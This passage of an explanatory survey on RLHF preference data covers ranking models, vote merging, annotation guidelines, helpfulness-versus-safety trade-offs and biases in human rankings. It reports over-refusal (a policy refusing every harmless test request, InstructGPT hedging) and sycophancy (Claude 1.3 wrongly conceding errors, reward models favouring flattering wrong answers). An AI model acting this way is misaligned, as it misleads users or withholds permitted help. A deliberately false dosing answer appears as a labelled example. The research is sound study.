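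A comparison on actual rankings supports this. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce to 15,000 rankings of the same five language models. Both put the five in the same order, and the 95% confidence intervals are less than half as wide under Plackett–Luce, as expected if it makes better use of each ranking. But the weakest model trails the next one by 0.36 under Bradley–Terry and by 0.61 under Plackett–Luce, a difference too large to be due to chance. Both methods should have found roughly the same gap if the rankings had followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly. The rankings probably didn't, in which case the proof that Plackett–Luce is more efficient no longer strictly applies.

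Someone ranking the drain answers might begin by throwing out D because it is dangerous, and only then look for the best of the others. In the Plackett–Luce model, however, the evaluator always works from the top down. The pairwise method doesn't depend on any such order, which may be a reason to prefer it even though it uses ideal data less efficiently. The two methods are identical for the many datasets with only two completions per turn.

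Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with either method, a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated score can do badly no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. In their example, which has four possible actions, the comparisons rarely test some actions, so one of these can get a high score by luck. A cautious policy, which marks down actions that the data covers poorly, comes close to the best possible result as the data grows. Zhu and colleagues see this as a justification for InstructGPT's penalty on drift, which better use of each ranking can't replace.

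### Merging the rankings of several people

If several people rank the same completions, the developer can train on all their comparisons or merge the rankings first. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) merged conflicting rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Tideman published in 1987. More than 13,500 volunteers created their public dataset by writing messages as both user and assistant and ranking the assistant replies to the same message.

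*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes the standard version, which first counts how many more people prefer the winner than the loser in each pair. It then accepts the results in order from the largest lead to the smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle with those already accepted. The accepted results determine the final order.

Suppose nine people rank three poems, X, Y and Z. Four rank them X, Y, Z; three rank them Y, Z, X; and two rank them Z, X, Y.

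| Pair | Votes | Lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y over Z | 7 to 2 | 5 | Accept |
| X over Y | 6 to 3 | 3 | Accept |
| Z over X | 5 to 4 | 1 | Reject, because it would complete a circle |

Each of the nine people is consistent, but as a group they prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Ranked pairs drops the preference with the smallest lead, Z over X, which puts X first, Y second and Z last. *p-orderings* (2025) notes that the method always gives a single final order if no two leads are equal.

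Two other methods would tie X and Y on these votes. Hitzig and colleagues merged the rankings in their study by averaging each completion's position, which here would give X and Y 1.89 each and put Z last at 2.22. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 27 comparisons would also give X and Y the same score, since each won 10 of its 18 comparisons. Whether the reward model learns that X is better than Y therefore depends on which method the developer chooses after everyone has voted.

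Ranked pairs has an advantage when some of the completions are nearly the same, as often happens when one model writes them all. It is "clone consistent", which means roughly that adding near-copies of one completion doesn't change how the others rank. With average positions, adding several slightly weaker versions of Y could move Y ahead of X, because the people who rank Y above X would push X down by several places instead of one.

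Merging also hides how divided people were, since a result of 5 to 4 ends up looking the same as a result of 9 to 0. This can make a scoring method look better than it would on individual votes. Hitzig and colleagues scored completions using criteria that participants had written and rated. The scores predicted a little over 60% of individual comparisons but matched the merged order on about 75% of pairs, mostly because averaging had removed much of the disagreement between people.

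The OpenAssistant rankings did not work especially well for reinforcement learning. With a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this final stage of training raised a rating of chat quality from 979 to 1,068 but lowered the score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because their reward models learned from rankings of text written by people but then had to score text written by a language model. The merging of the rankings may have been fine. The team also used the merged rankings without a reward model, by training one version of a model called Falcon to imitate only the top-ranked conversations.

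### Using the strength of a preference

A plain ranking doesn't show whether A is far better than B or only a little better. Developers who ask for a strength can use it in several ways, and Wang and colleagues compared them on the Nvidia data. They coded the strength $m$ as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With a gap $g$ between the scores of the chosen and the rejected response, the three versions of the loss are

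$$\text{regular: } -\log\sigma(g) \qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(g - m) \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(g)$$

The regular version doesn't use the strength of the preference. The margin version, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, trains the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two completions' scores when the preference is stronger. The Nvidia team introduced the scaled version, which has the same effect as including a "much better" comparison in the dataset three times.

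For A and B in the drain example, the gap is 1 and the regular loss is 0.31. If the evaluator had called A "much better", the margin loss would be 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. The margin loss remains high until the gap is well above 3, so it keeps pushing the scores apart even if everyone would agree that a gap of 2 is enough. Under the margin loss, a gap of 1 also no longer means that the higher-scoring completion has a 73% chance of being preferred.

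The team also tested regression, in which the reward model learns to predict the separate helpfulness ratings without using comparisons. Developers had long disagreed about which approach was better, and no public dataset had allowed a fair test, because each approach needs annotations in its own format. The Nvidia annotators had supplied both formats for the same prompts and responses. The team started every reward model from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better reply higher.

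| Training method | Overall score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotations. The near-tie between regression and the scaled version supports this. The advantage of using preference strength is less certain, because the scaled version scored higher than the regular one on difficult chat prompts (83.5 against 80.3) and safety (93.2 against 90.5) but lower on mathematics and programming (96.0 against 97.9).

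The advantage also nearly vanished when the team used the same losses to train a policy with direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a test in which another language model judges the answers, the regular, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points. The team calls the scaled version the best of the three, but the differences on this test are much smaller than the uncertainty.

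Combining the two formats looks more promising. The best result in the table came from a reward model trained first to predict the ratings and then on the comparisons. After a further adjustment to its parameters, it scored 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the public leaderboard in October 2024. The ratings and comparisons seem to contain somewhat different information, even though the same people gave both.

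Annotators had also explained each choice in writing, and the team trained models to write such an explanation before naming the better response. These models scored 88.1, while models trained to name the better response without an explanation scored 90.0. The explanations might be more useful in a larger dataset, since this one had fewer than 7,000 training pairs and annotators could write whatever they liked.

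Ratings have one practical advantage over comparisons. A reward model trained on them scores responses on the annotators' scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, so a developer can use it to throw out every response below a 3. By contrast, the Nvidia team's best Bradley–Terry model scored the RewardBench replies between −33.5 and 2.7, and none of these scores has a fixed meaning on its own.

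## By which criteria do evaluators rank, and what if the criteria conflict?

All the methods for turning rankings into training data take the order of the completions as given. Evaluators decide that order partly by their own taste and partly by following written instructions. The instructions matter most when one completion is better than another in some respects and worse in others.

Ouyang and colleagues kept revising their instructions during the InstructGPT project. In the version for the final evaluations, contractors had to judge whether completions were helpful, truthful and harmless.

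Usefulness was the broadest criterion. A useful completion does what the user wants in clear language, without rambling. If the user worded the question badly, it answers the question they meant, and if the request is too confusing, it asks for clarification. It also avoids unfounded assumptions, for example that "football" means American football, or that a user who asks for a draft reply to an emailed invitation wants to decline it.

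To be factual, a completion had to avoid false statements, and a summary could contain only information from the original text. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the completion had to correct the false premise, and calling the matter unclear wasn't enough.

Safety covered harm to people, property, the environment and institutions that people depend on. It also covered tone, so a completion should treat people kindly and not insult or threaten anyone. Bad practical advice counted as unsafe, but sexual or violent content counted against a completion only if the user hadn't requested it. In borderline cases, contractors had to imagine which completion they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

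### Labels that record the reasons

A ranking doesn't record why an evaluator placed one completion above another, so the InstructGPT contractors graded each completion from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it before they ranked the set. Four questions were about the task: whether the completion failed to follow the instruction, satisfied explicit constraints, made things up, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The other seven were about sexual content, violent content, harmful advice, insults to a protected group, encouragement of violence or self-harm, opinions, and moral judgements.

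These labels showed, for example, that InstructGPT followed constraints such as a two-paragraph limit more often than GPT-3 did. Most of the other problems came up too rarely in customers' prompts to show a reliable difference between the models.

The team also tried a label for "potentially harmful" completions, but gave it up because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Contractors could tell whether an answer contained violence, but not what would happen to it afterwards, because the prompts came from a website where customers tried out the models. An insulting message is harmful if a chatbot sends it to someone, but a developer might want hundreds of such messages to train a filter that detects insults.

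### Scoring each quality separately

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia's annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The company later tested these ratings against comparisons. Helpfulness rates the response overall, correctness covers both accuracy and completeness, and coherence means being clear and free of contradictions. The other two, complexity and verbosity, describe a response without judging its quality. A 4 for complexity means an expert could have written it, and a 4 for verbosity means it is longer than the user expected.

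Helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Coherence may matter more than its correlation suggests, because coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4 and had little room to vary. The 0.94 is also hard to interpret. Correctness overlaps with helpfulness by definition, since its guidelines include whether the response completes the task, and an annotator who likes a response may simply give it high scores for both.

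One example in the guidelines shows that instruction-following can affect the helpfulness score even when both responses are correct. The user supplies a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The response "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets a 3. Both get a 4 for correctness.

Annotators also gave each response a pass or fail for safety. A response failed if it contained hate speech, sexually explicit content, the promotion of illegal acts or a single curse word.

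Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the five attributes and added an order of priority for choosing between two responses. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then clarity. Within correctness, following the instruction comes before factual accuracy. Annotators should use length and complexity only to decide between responses that are otherwise equal, and in a tie they should slightly prefer the shorter one.

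Annotators also have to judge how serious mistakes are instead of counting them. If a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that gets only the team wrong.

| | InstructGPT's final evaluations | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the request | Part of usefulness, with extra labels | Part of correctness and helpfulness | Part of correctness, ahead of factual accuracy |
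| Facts | A criterion of its own | Part of correctness | Part of correctness |
| Length | Rambling counts against a completion | A separate, neutral score | Decides only ties |
| Tone | Kindness, with a label for moral judgement | A checkbox for changes of style | A checkbox for changes of style |
| Safety | A criterion of its own | Pass or fail | Annotators skip unsafe requests |
| Conflicts | Factuality and safety usually come first | Separate scores | A fixed order of priority |

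Evaluators don't necessarily follow the guideline when they rank. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, and the team searched these for words related to each attribute. About 49% of the justifications contained a word related to correctness, about as many contained one related to coherence, and 31% contained one related to length. The 31% seems high for an attribute that should only break ties, but the list of words for length included "detailed" and "thorough", so some of these annotators probably meant that a response was more complete.

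### One request, three orders

The criteria often lead to the same ranking. In the drain example, advice to mix bleach and vinegar is false, useless and dangerous. Answers are harder to rank when a user writes that their blood pressure tablets don't seem to be working, their doctor is away for two weeks, and they want to know how to raise the dose.

| | What the completion tells the user |
|---|---|
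| E | A correct and complete schedule of the increases that doctors use for this drug, with no warning. |
| F | Doctors raise the dose in small steps and check the patient each time, because too much can make you faint. Ask a pharmacist or another doctor today. |
| G | I can't help with that. |
| H | Blood pressure tablets are always safe at twice the dose, so double yours tonight. |

Three evaluators who each put a different criterion first could all follow their instructions and still produce three different orders.

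| First criterion | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | E, H, F, G | E and H both give the user a dose |
| Factuality | E, F, G, H | Only H makes a false claim, and usefulness separates the others |
| Safety | F, G, E, H | F directs the user to supervised care, while E and H could lead to an overdose |

H comes second in the first row only if the evaluator counts any direct answer as useful. The close link between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 suggests that most people would mark H down if they knew it was false, but an evaluator who knows little about the drug might miss the error.

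G is also hard to rank, because it does no direct harm but the user may give up on getting advice and double the dose anyway. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, includes scoring guidance under which a bare refusal always gets 0 for harmlessness. A refusal can score higher only if it offers a next step or tries to reduce the harm, and a score of 2 or 3 requires a thorough explanation.

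OpenAI used nearly the opposite rule for requests it wanted its model to refuse outright. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a short apology with a statement that the model can't help got 7 out of 7, and annotators took points off for extra words or a judgemental tone. Both rules are meant to make models safer, but a reward model would learn to score G high if trained under one and low if trained under the other.

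### A single ranking with a priority rule

The simplest way to settle such conflicts is to tell evaluators which criterion comes first and collect one ranking. Ouyang and colleagues put usefulness above factuality and safety while collecting training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations because factuality and safety were what they "really care about". A contractor who followed these rules would have ranked E first during training but marked the finished model down for writing it in the final evaluations.

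The team chose not to put safety first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and the right refusals depend on the product. The model might also have generalized too far and refused harmless requests. As a result of this choice, InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when that could lead to harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

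As an exception to the rule for the final evaluations, contractors could prefer a completion that was much more useful and only slightly less factual or safe, provided the stakes were low. A detailed film recommendation with a slightly wrong release date could therefore rank above a vague one with no mistakes. The exception wouldn't apply to E, because the instructions name medical advice as a high-stakes domain.

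A priority rule keeps the data simple, since each prompt still has one ranking and only one reward model is needed. But if an evaluator ranks F above E, the comparison doesn't show whether they thought F was more useful or only safer.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia avoids most of these conflicts by telling annotators to flag and skip prompts that request unsafe content or medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, whatever the user's intention. This includes a novelist's question about how a character could build a bomb to escape from prison. The annotators therefore never rank E to H, and the only part of the scoring that reflects the problem is a checkbox for an "unwarranted refusal".

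Skipping makes sense for a dataset about usefulness, and a reward model may learn some safety without the skipped examples. HelpSteer2 didn't focus on safety either, but the reward models trained on it scored about 92% on the part of RewardBench that tests whether a reward model scores a refusal higher when a user asks for something unsafe. That result still gives a developer little guidance on the difference between F and G, since neither gives the dose.

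### Two datasets and two reward models

For Llama 2, Meta collected separate comparisons for usefulness and safety, so evaluators did not have to weigh one against the other. The two sets had different guidelines, and Meta trained a separate reward model on each.

Meta still had to combine the two scores to train the policy. It used only the safety score for prompts it had tagged as likely to produce unsafe replies, and for any reply with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise it used the usefulness score. If Meta had tagged the question about blood pressure tablets, the safety score alone would have determined the ranking of the four completions. F's advice to see a pharmacist would then have raised its score only if evaluators had treated such advice as a matter of safety.

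### Two rankings of the same completions

Llama 2's two reward models learned from different sets of comparisons. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead had crowdworkers judge the same completions twice. They took the method from BeaverTails, a dataset that several of them had helped create earlier that year.

A crowdworker first checks a completion against 14 categories of harm and labels it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. The crowdworker then sees two completions for the same prompt and decides which is more useful and, independently, which is safer. For the blood pressure question, the crowdworker would label E unsafe and F safe, then choose E as more useful and F as safer.

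To test whether this helps, Dai and colleagues also collected a single overall preference for the completions from their first round. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on usefulness and 66.53% on safety. When the researchers inspected 10% of the data, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones.

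These results support the idea that people find it confusing to weigh two criteria at once. The improvement is modest, though, given that random choices between two completions would agree about half the time. Some of it also comes from no longer asking evaluators to choose between the criteria, which is the hardest part of the task. Two people can agree that E is more useful and F is safer and still disagree about which answer the model should give.

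### From two rankings to one policy

The usefulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The safety comparisons train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful completions. For a pair in which completion $w$ is the more harmful, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(w) - C(l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(l)\big)$$

where $C$ is the cost, and $s$ is +1 for a completion with the label "unsafe" and −1 for one with the label "safe". The first term is the familiar Bradley–Terry loss. The other two terms push unsafe completions above zero and safe ones below it.

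Suppose E has a cost of 2 and F a cost of −2. The three terms are about 0.02, 0.13 and 0.13, and their unrounded sum is about 0.27. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but the total rises to 1.34 because F now has a positive cost despite its "safe" label. Comparisons alone can't fix the zero point of a score, as the Bradley–Terry formula showed, but the safety labels do, so a developer can set a meaningful limit on cost.

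The developer could also multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the usefulness score. The ranking then depends heavily on the weight. Suppose E, F and G have usefulness scores of 3, 1 and −2 and costs of 2, −2 and −3. E ranks first if the weight is below 0.5, F if it is between 0.5 and 3, and G if it is above 3.

| Weight on cost | E | F | G | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
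| 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.02 | −1.97 | E, the full schedule |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | F, the warning |
| 10 | −17 | 21 | 28 | G, the bare refusal |

Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still fell short of the team's own method when GPT-4 was the judge.

That method adjusts the weight on harm during training to maximize the policy's average usefulness score while keeping its average harm score below a limit. The weight rises when the average harm score is too high and falls once it is within the limit, so the policy doesn't keep getting more cautious after it is already safe enough.

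An average can hide rare but serious failures. Nine replies with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 5 average −1.3, which is below a limit of 0. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every reply, but found that hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on their work, points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit.

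The team applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of its responses to test prompts that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more useful. When the researchers trained a model on the overall preferences in the conventional way, it became much more useful, but its safety improved far less.

It isn't clear how much of that difference comes from the separate rankings, because the two models were also trained differently. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on separate preferences did significantly better than those trained on a single preference, but it too used Safe RLHF for the separate preferences and ordinary RLHF for the single one. A fairer test would combine the two rankings into one by a fixed rule and train on it in the conventional way.

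### How detailed should the instructions be?

Evaluators who rank usefulness and safety separately still need definitions of "useful" and "safe", and developers disagree about how detailed these should be. One argument against long instructions is that they lead evaluators to express the developer's preferences as well as their own. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to InstructGPT, because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered evaluators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

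The instructions Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors may have had at least one unwanted effect. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging comes partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about what one doesn't know. They didn't test this by collecting rankings under a different instruction, but the explanation fits how reward models learn. If contractors favour cautious wording where caution is right, the reward model may learn to score it highly everywhere.

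Detailed rules also go out of date. HelpSteer3-Preference has a checkbox for responses that are outdated "as of July 2024". Anyone who reuses the guideline would have to change the date, which is easy, but the rankings collected under the old rule would remain in the dataset. Mu and colleagues had this problem at OpenAI. Their reward model had learned from outdated safety data, and the policy trained with it refused too many harmless requests.

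Vague instructions also cause problems, because evaluators fill the gaps with their own assumptions. In one of the OpenAI experiments, people ranked replies to users who had written about self-harm. Some evaluators favoured replies with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A more precise instruction would have prevented this, but only if its writers had anticipated the problem.

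Detailed instructions seem easier to justify for safety than for taste. A developer can explain when a hotline number is useful, and users in other countries suffer if it doesn't. Rules for choosing the better of two poems are much harder to write, and evaluators who followed them closely would tell the developer little it didn't already know.

### What went wrong with OpenAI's safety rankings

Even detailed rules and experienced annotators may not be enough. Mu and colleagues collected safety data from people who had labelled similar prompts for several months and knew the company's policies. For each of about 6,700 conversations, an annotator sampled four completions, rated them from 1 to 7, and supplied an ideal answer. The team added this safety data to a much larger set about usefulness, and it made up only about 1% of the reward model's comparisons.

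The first policy trained with this data refused every request in the team's test set that it should have answered. It also got a perfect safety score, which any model would get by refusing everything. The comparisons for harmless requests had included too few low-ranked refusals for the reward model to learn that needless refusals are bad. Annotators could have followed their instructions perfectly and still left this gap, because it depends on which completions they were given to rank. A similar gap had made Anthropic's early policies overcautious.

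OpenAI's team repaired the data and then compared three policies. The team trained the first only on usefulness data and the second on the human safety rankings as well. For the third, it replaced those rankings with rules that a language model applied. Researchers judged the replies without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Safety training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
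|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules began as the kind of instructions that annotators receive. The team broke them into simple statements about a completion, such as that it contains an apology, refuses the request or criticizes the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula adds the results to the score from the usefulness reward model:

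$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{usefulness}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the probability that statement $i$ is true and $w_i$ is its weight, which is negative if the statement describes a fault. The actual system also includes probabilities for broader classes such as "ideal". The researchers had to label only 518 completions by hand to tune the instructions for the language model. If the policy on refusals changes, they can rewrite the statements and refit the weights without collecting new rankings.

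The policy trained with rules has the higher combined score, but that score weights avoiding disallowed content and answering harmless requests equally. A developer who thinks one dangerous answer is worse than several needless refusals might prefer the policy trained on human rankings. The sample was also small, with 283 requests that the model should answer and only 70 that it should refuse outright. Training on human rankings did make the model safer, though it also led to more refusals. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the policy trained on human rankings avoided disallowed content 99.8% of the time by an automatic measure, compared with 96.0% for the policy trained with rules.

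The approach also needs a capable language model to apply the rules. The largest model tested judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time on the researchers' hand-labelled examples, and the smallest 43.8%. Someone must also be able to write the rules. Mu and colleagues present the method as suited to well-specified policies, which leaves most questions of style and taste to people.

### What developers do now

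The largest developers mostly don't publish how they settle these conflicts today. Anthropic's system card lists preference selection and safety evaluation separately, which would fit separate judgements of usefulness and safety, but it doesn't explain how the company combines them.

HelpSteer3-Preference discloses more about its methods. For harder tasks, Nvidia hired specialists as well as writing longer guidelines. Annotators for science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for programming needed work experience in software. Programming annotators also checked whether code had enough comments, and annotators working in languages other than English marked down replies in the wrong language. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest language models and could have used them as annotators.

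## Do rankings reward accuracy or the appearance of it?

Suppose two answers to the question about the blocked drain both tell the user not to add vinegar. One says in a single cautious sentence that the mixture probably gives off chlorine gas. The other confidently explains in three tidy paragraphs that it gives off mustard gas. An evaluator who isn't a chemist would notice the second answer's length, fluency and confidence at once, but would have to look up the chemistry to learn that it is wrong.

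Factuality is probably the hardest criterion to rank by, though the difficulty depends on the task. An evaluator ranking summaries of an article can compare each one with the article. For an open question, the evaluator has to find a source, decide whether to trust it, and repeat this for each claim. Ranking four answers with ten claims each would take forty checks.

### What lowers an overall score

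Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much factual errors matter to people who judge overall quality. They collected 900 texts from four language models and from human-written references. The tasks were to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether it contained any of ten errors:

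- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring format or length requirements
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency with the information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors:

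$$\text{score} \approx b - \sum_k w_k e_k$$

Here, $b$ is the expected score of a text with no errors, $e_k$ is 1 if error $k$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is how much that error lowers the score. They used Lasso regression, which penalizes large weights and sets the weakest ones to zero.

Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four of the ten error types got no weight, but these were the rarest, each occurring in fewer than 1% of texts, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harmful content. Rarity can't explain why refusals lowered the score more than factual errors did, since refusals were rarer.

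Factual errors may have low weight because people care little about them or because they don't notice them. The group that looked for errors was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, while the group that gave overall scores was not. The second explanation therefore seems more likely, though the regression can't separate the two. The distinction makes little difference for training a reward model, because an error that nobody notices can't lower a completion's rank.

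The separate error labels also had problems. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Evaluators rated these texts below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time, and correctly marked them as irrelevant. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt and they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find errors to match it.

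The same habit may partly explain why correctness and helpfulness are closely linked in Nvidia's HelpSteer2, where the same annotators scored both. Hosking and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups of annotators, and they found that facts played a much weaker role.

### Confident wording hides errors

To test whether tone affects the labels, the same team gave the models hidden style instructions. One told the model to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to answer authoritatively and persuasively. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers labeled the resulting texts, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of texts.

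| Instructed tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in authoritative texts, while crowdworkers reported the fewest there. The error rate crowdworkers reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious texts, but only about a tenth of it for authoritative ones. Cautious texts were also shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

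The exact percentages are uncertain. Each is based on about 60 texts at most, so two or three texts could account for the difference between 20.3% and 24.6%. The researchers also knew what they hoped to find, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The pattern in the crowdworkers' labels is better supported, because it also appeared when other people rated how assertive each text sounded, regardless of the instruction the model had received.

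Complex language had a weaker effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, but the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that people reward an assertive tone. Still, a reward model trained on these scores could learn to favour that tone. Llama 2's chat model, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models also differed in many other ways.

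### Do people simply prefer longer answers?

In the same data, quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, and then fell. This looks like a bias if the extra words add nothing, but a longer answer may cover more of what the user asked.

There is evidence that rankings reward accuracy and evidence that they reward the appearance of it. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. They link this to a wordy, chatty style. In a 2024 paper on misleading models, Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy trained on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange wrote longer but worse replies.

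However, length explained only a small part of the win rate of OpenAI's largest summarization policy, and verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset. The HelpSteer2 annotators scored verbosity separately, though, which may have made them less likely to reward length for its own sake.

A preference for longer replies can do little harm in a single ranking but become a problem in training, because adding words is an easy way for a policy to raise its score. The bias can also favour shorter replies. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had 14 language models judge pairs of replies before any special training, and most of them favoured the shorter one. The scoring method contributed to this by adding up the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens. Since these are never positive, each additional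 token tends to lower the total.

### Agreement with the user

An answer can also appeal to an evaluator by agreeing with what the user believes. Researchers call this sycophancy when it comes at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When a user questioned an answer, for example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers have since replaced these models, but the paper's analysis of preference data is still relevant.

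The team took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's work with two replies per turn. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A model then predicted the human choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

The value $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of feature differences in place of the difference in scores. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

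Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply evaluators preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points (a weight of about 0.24). Evaluators therefore slightly favored both agreement and truth, and a reply that flattered the user but was less accurate could still win.

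Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and asked crowdworkers to choose between a reply that corrected the user with an explanation and one that convincingly agreed. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The test was severe, because the team had picked each sycophantic reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples and the crowdworkers couldn't use the internet. But the crowdworkers had no stake in the matter, since the mistaken belief was supposedly someone else's.

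The reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on human choices, scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. An accurate reply therefore also has to be useful to compete with a persuasive wrong one.

### When agreement is appropriate

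An evaluator can prefer agreement without making a mistake, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. A language model first judged whether the user's claims were valid, then placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

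| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

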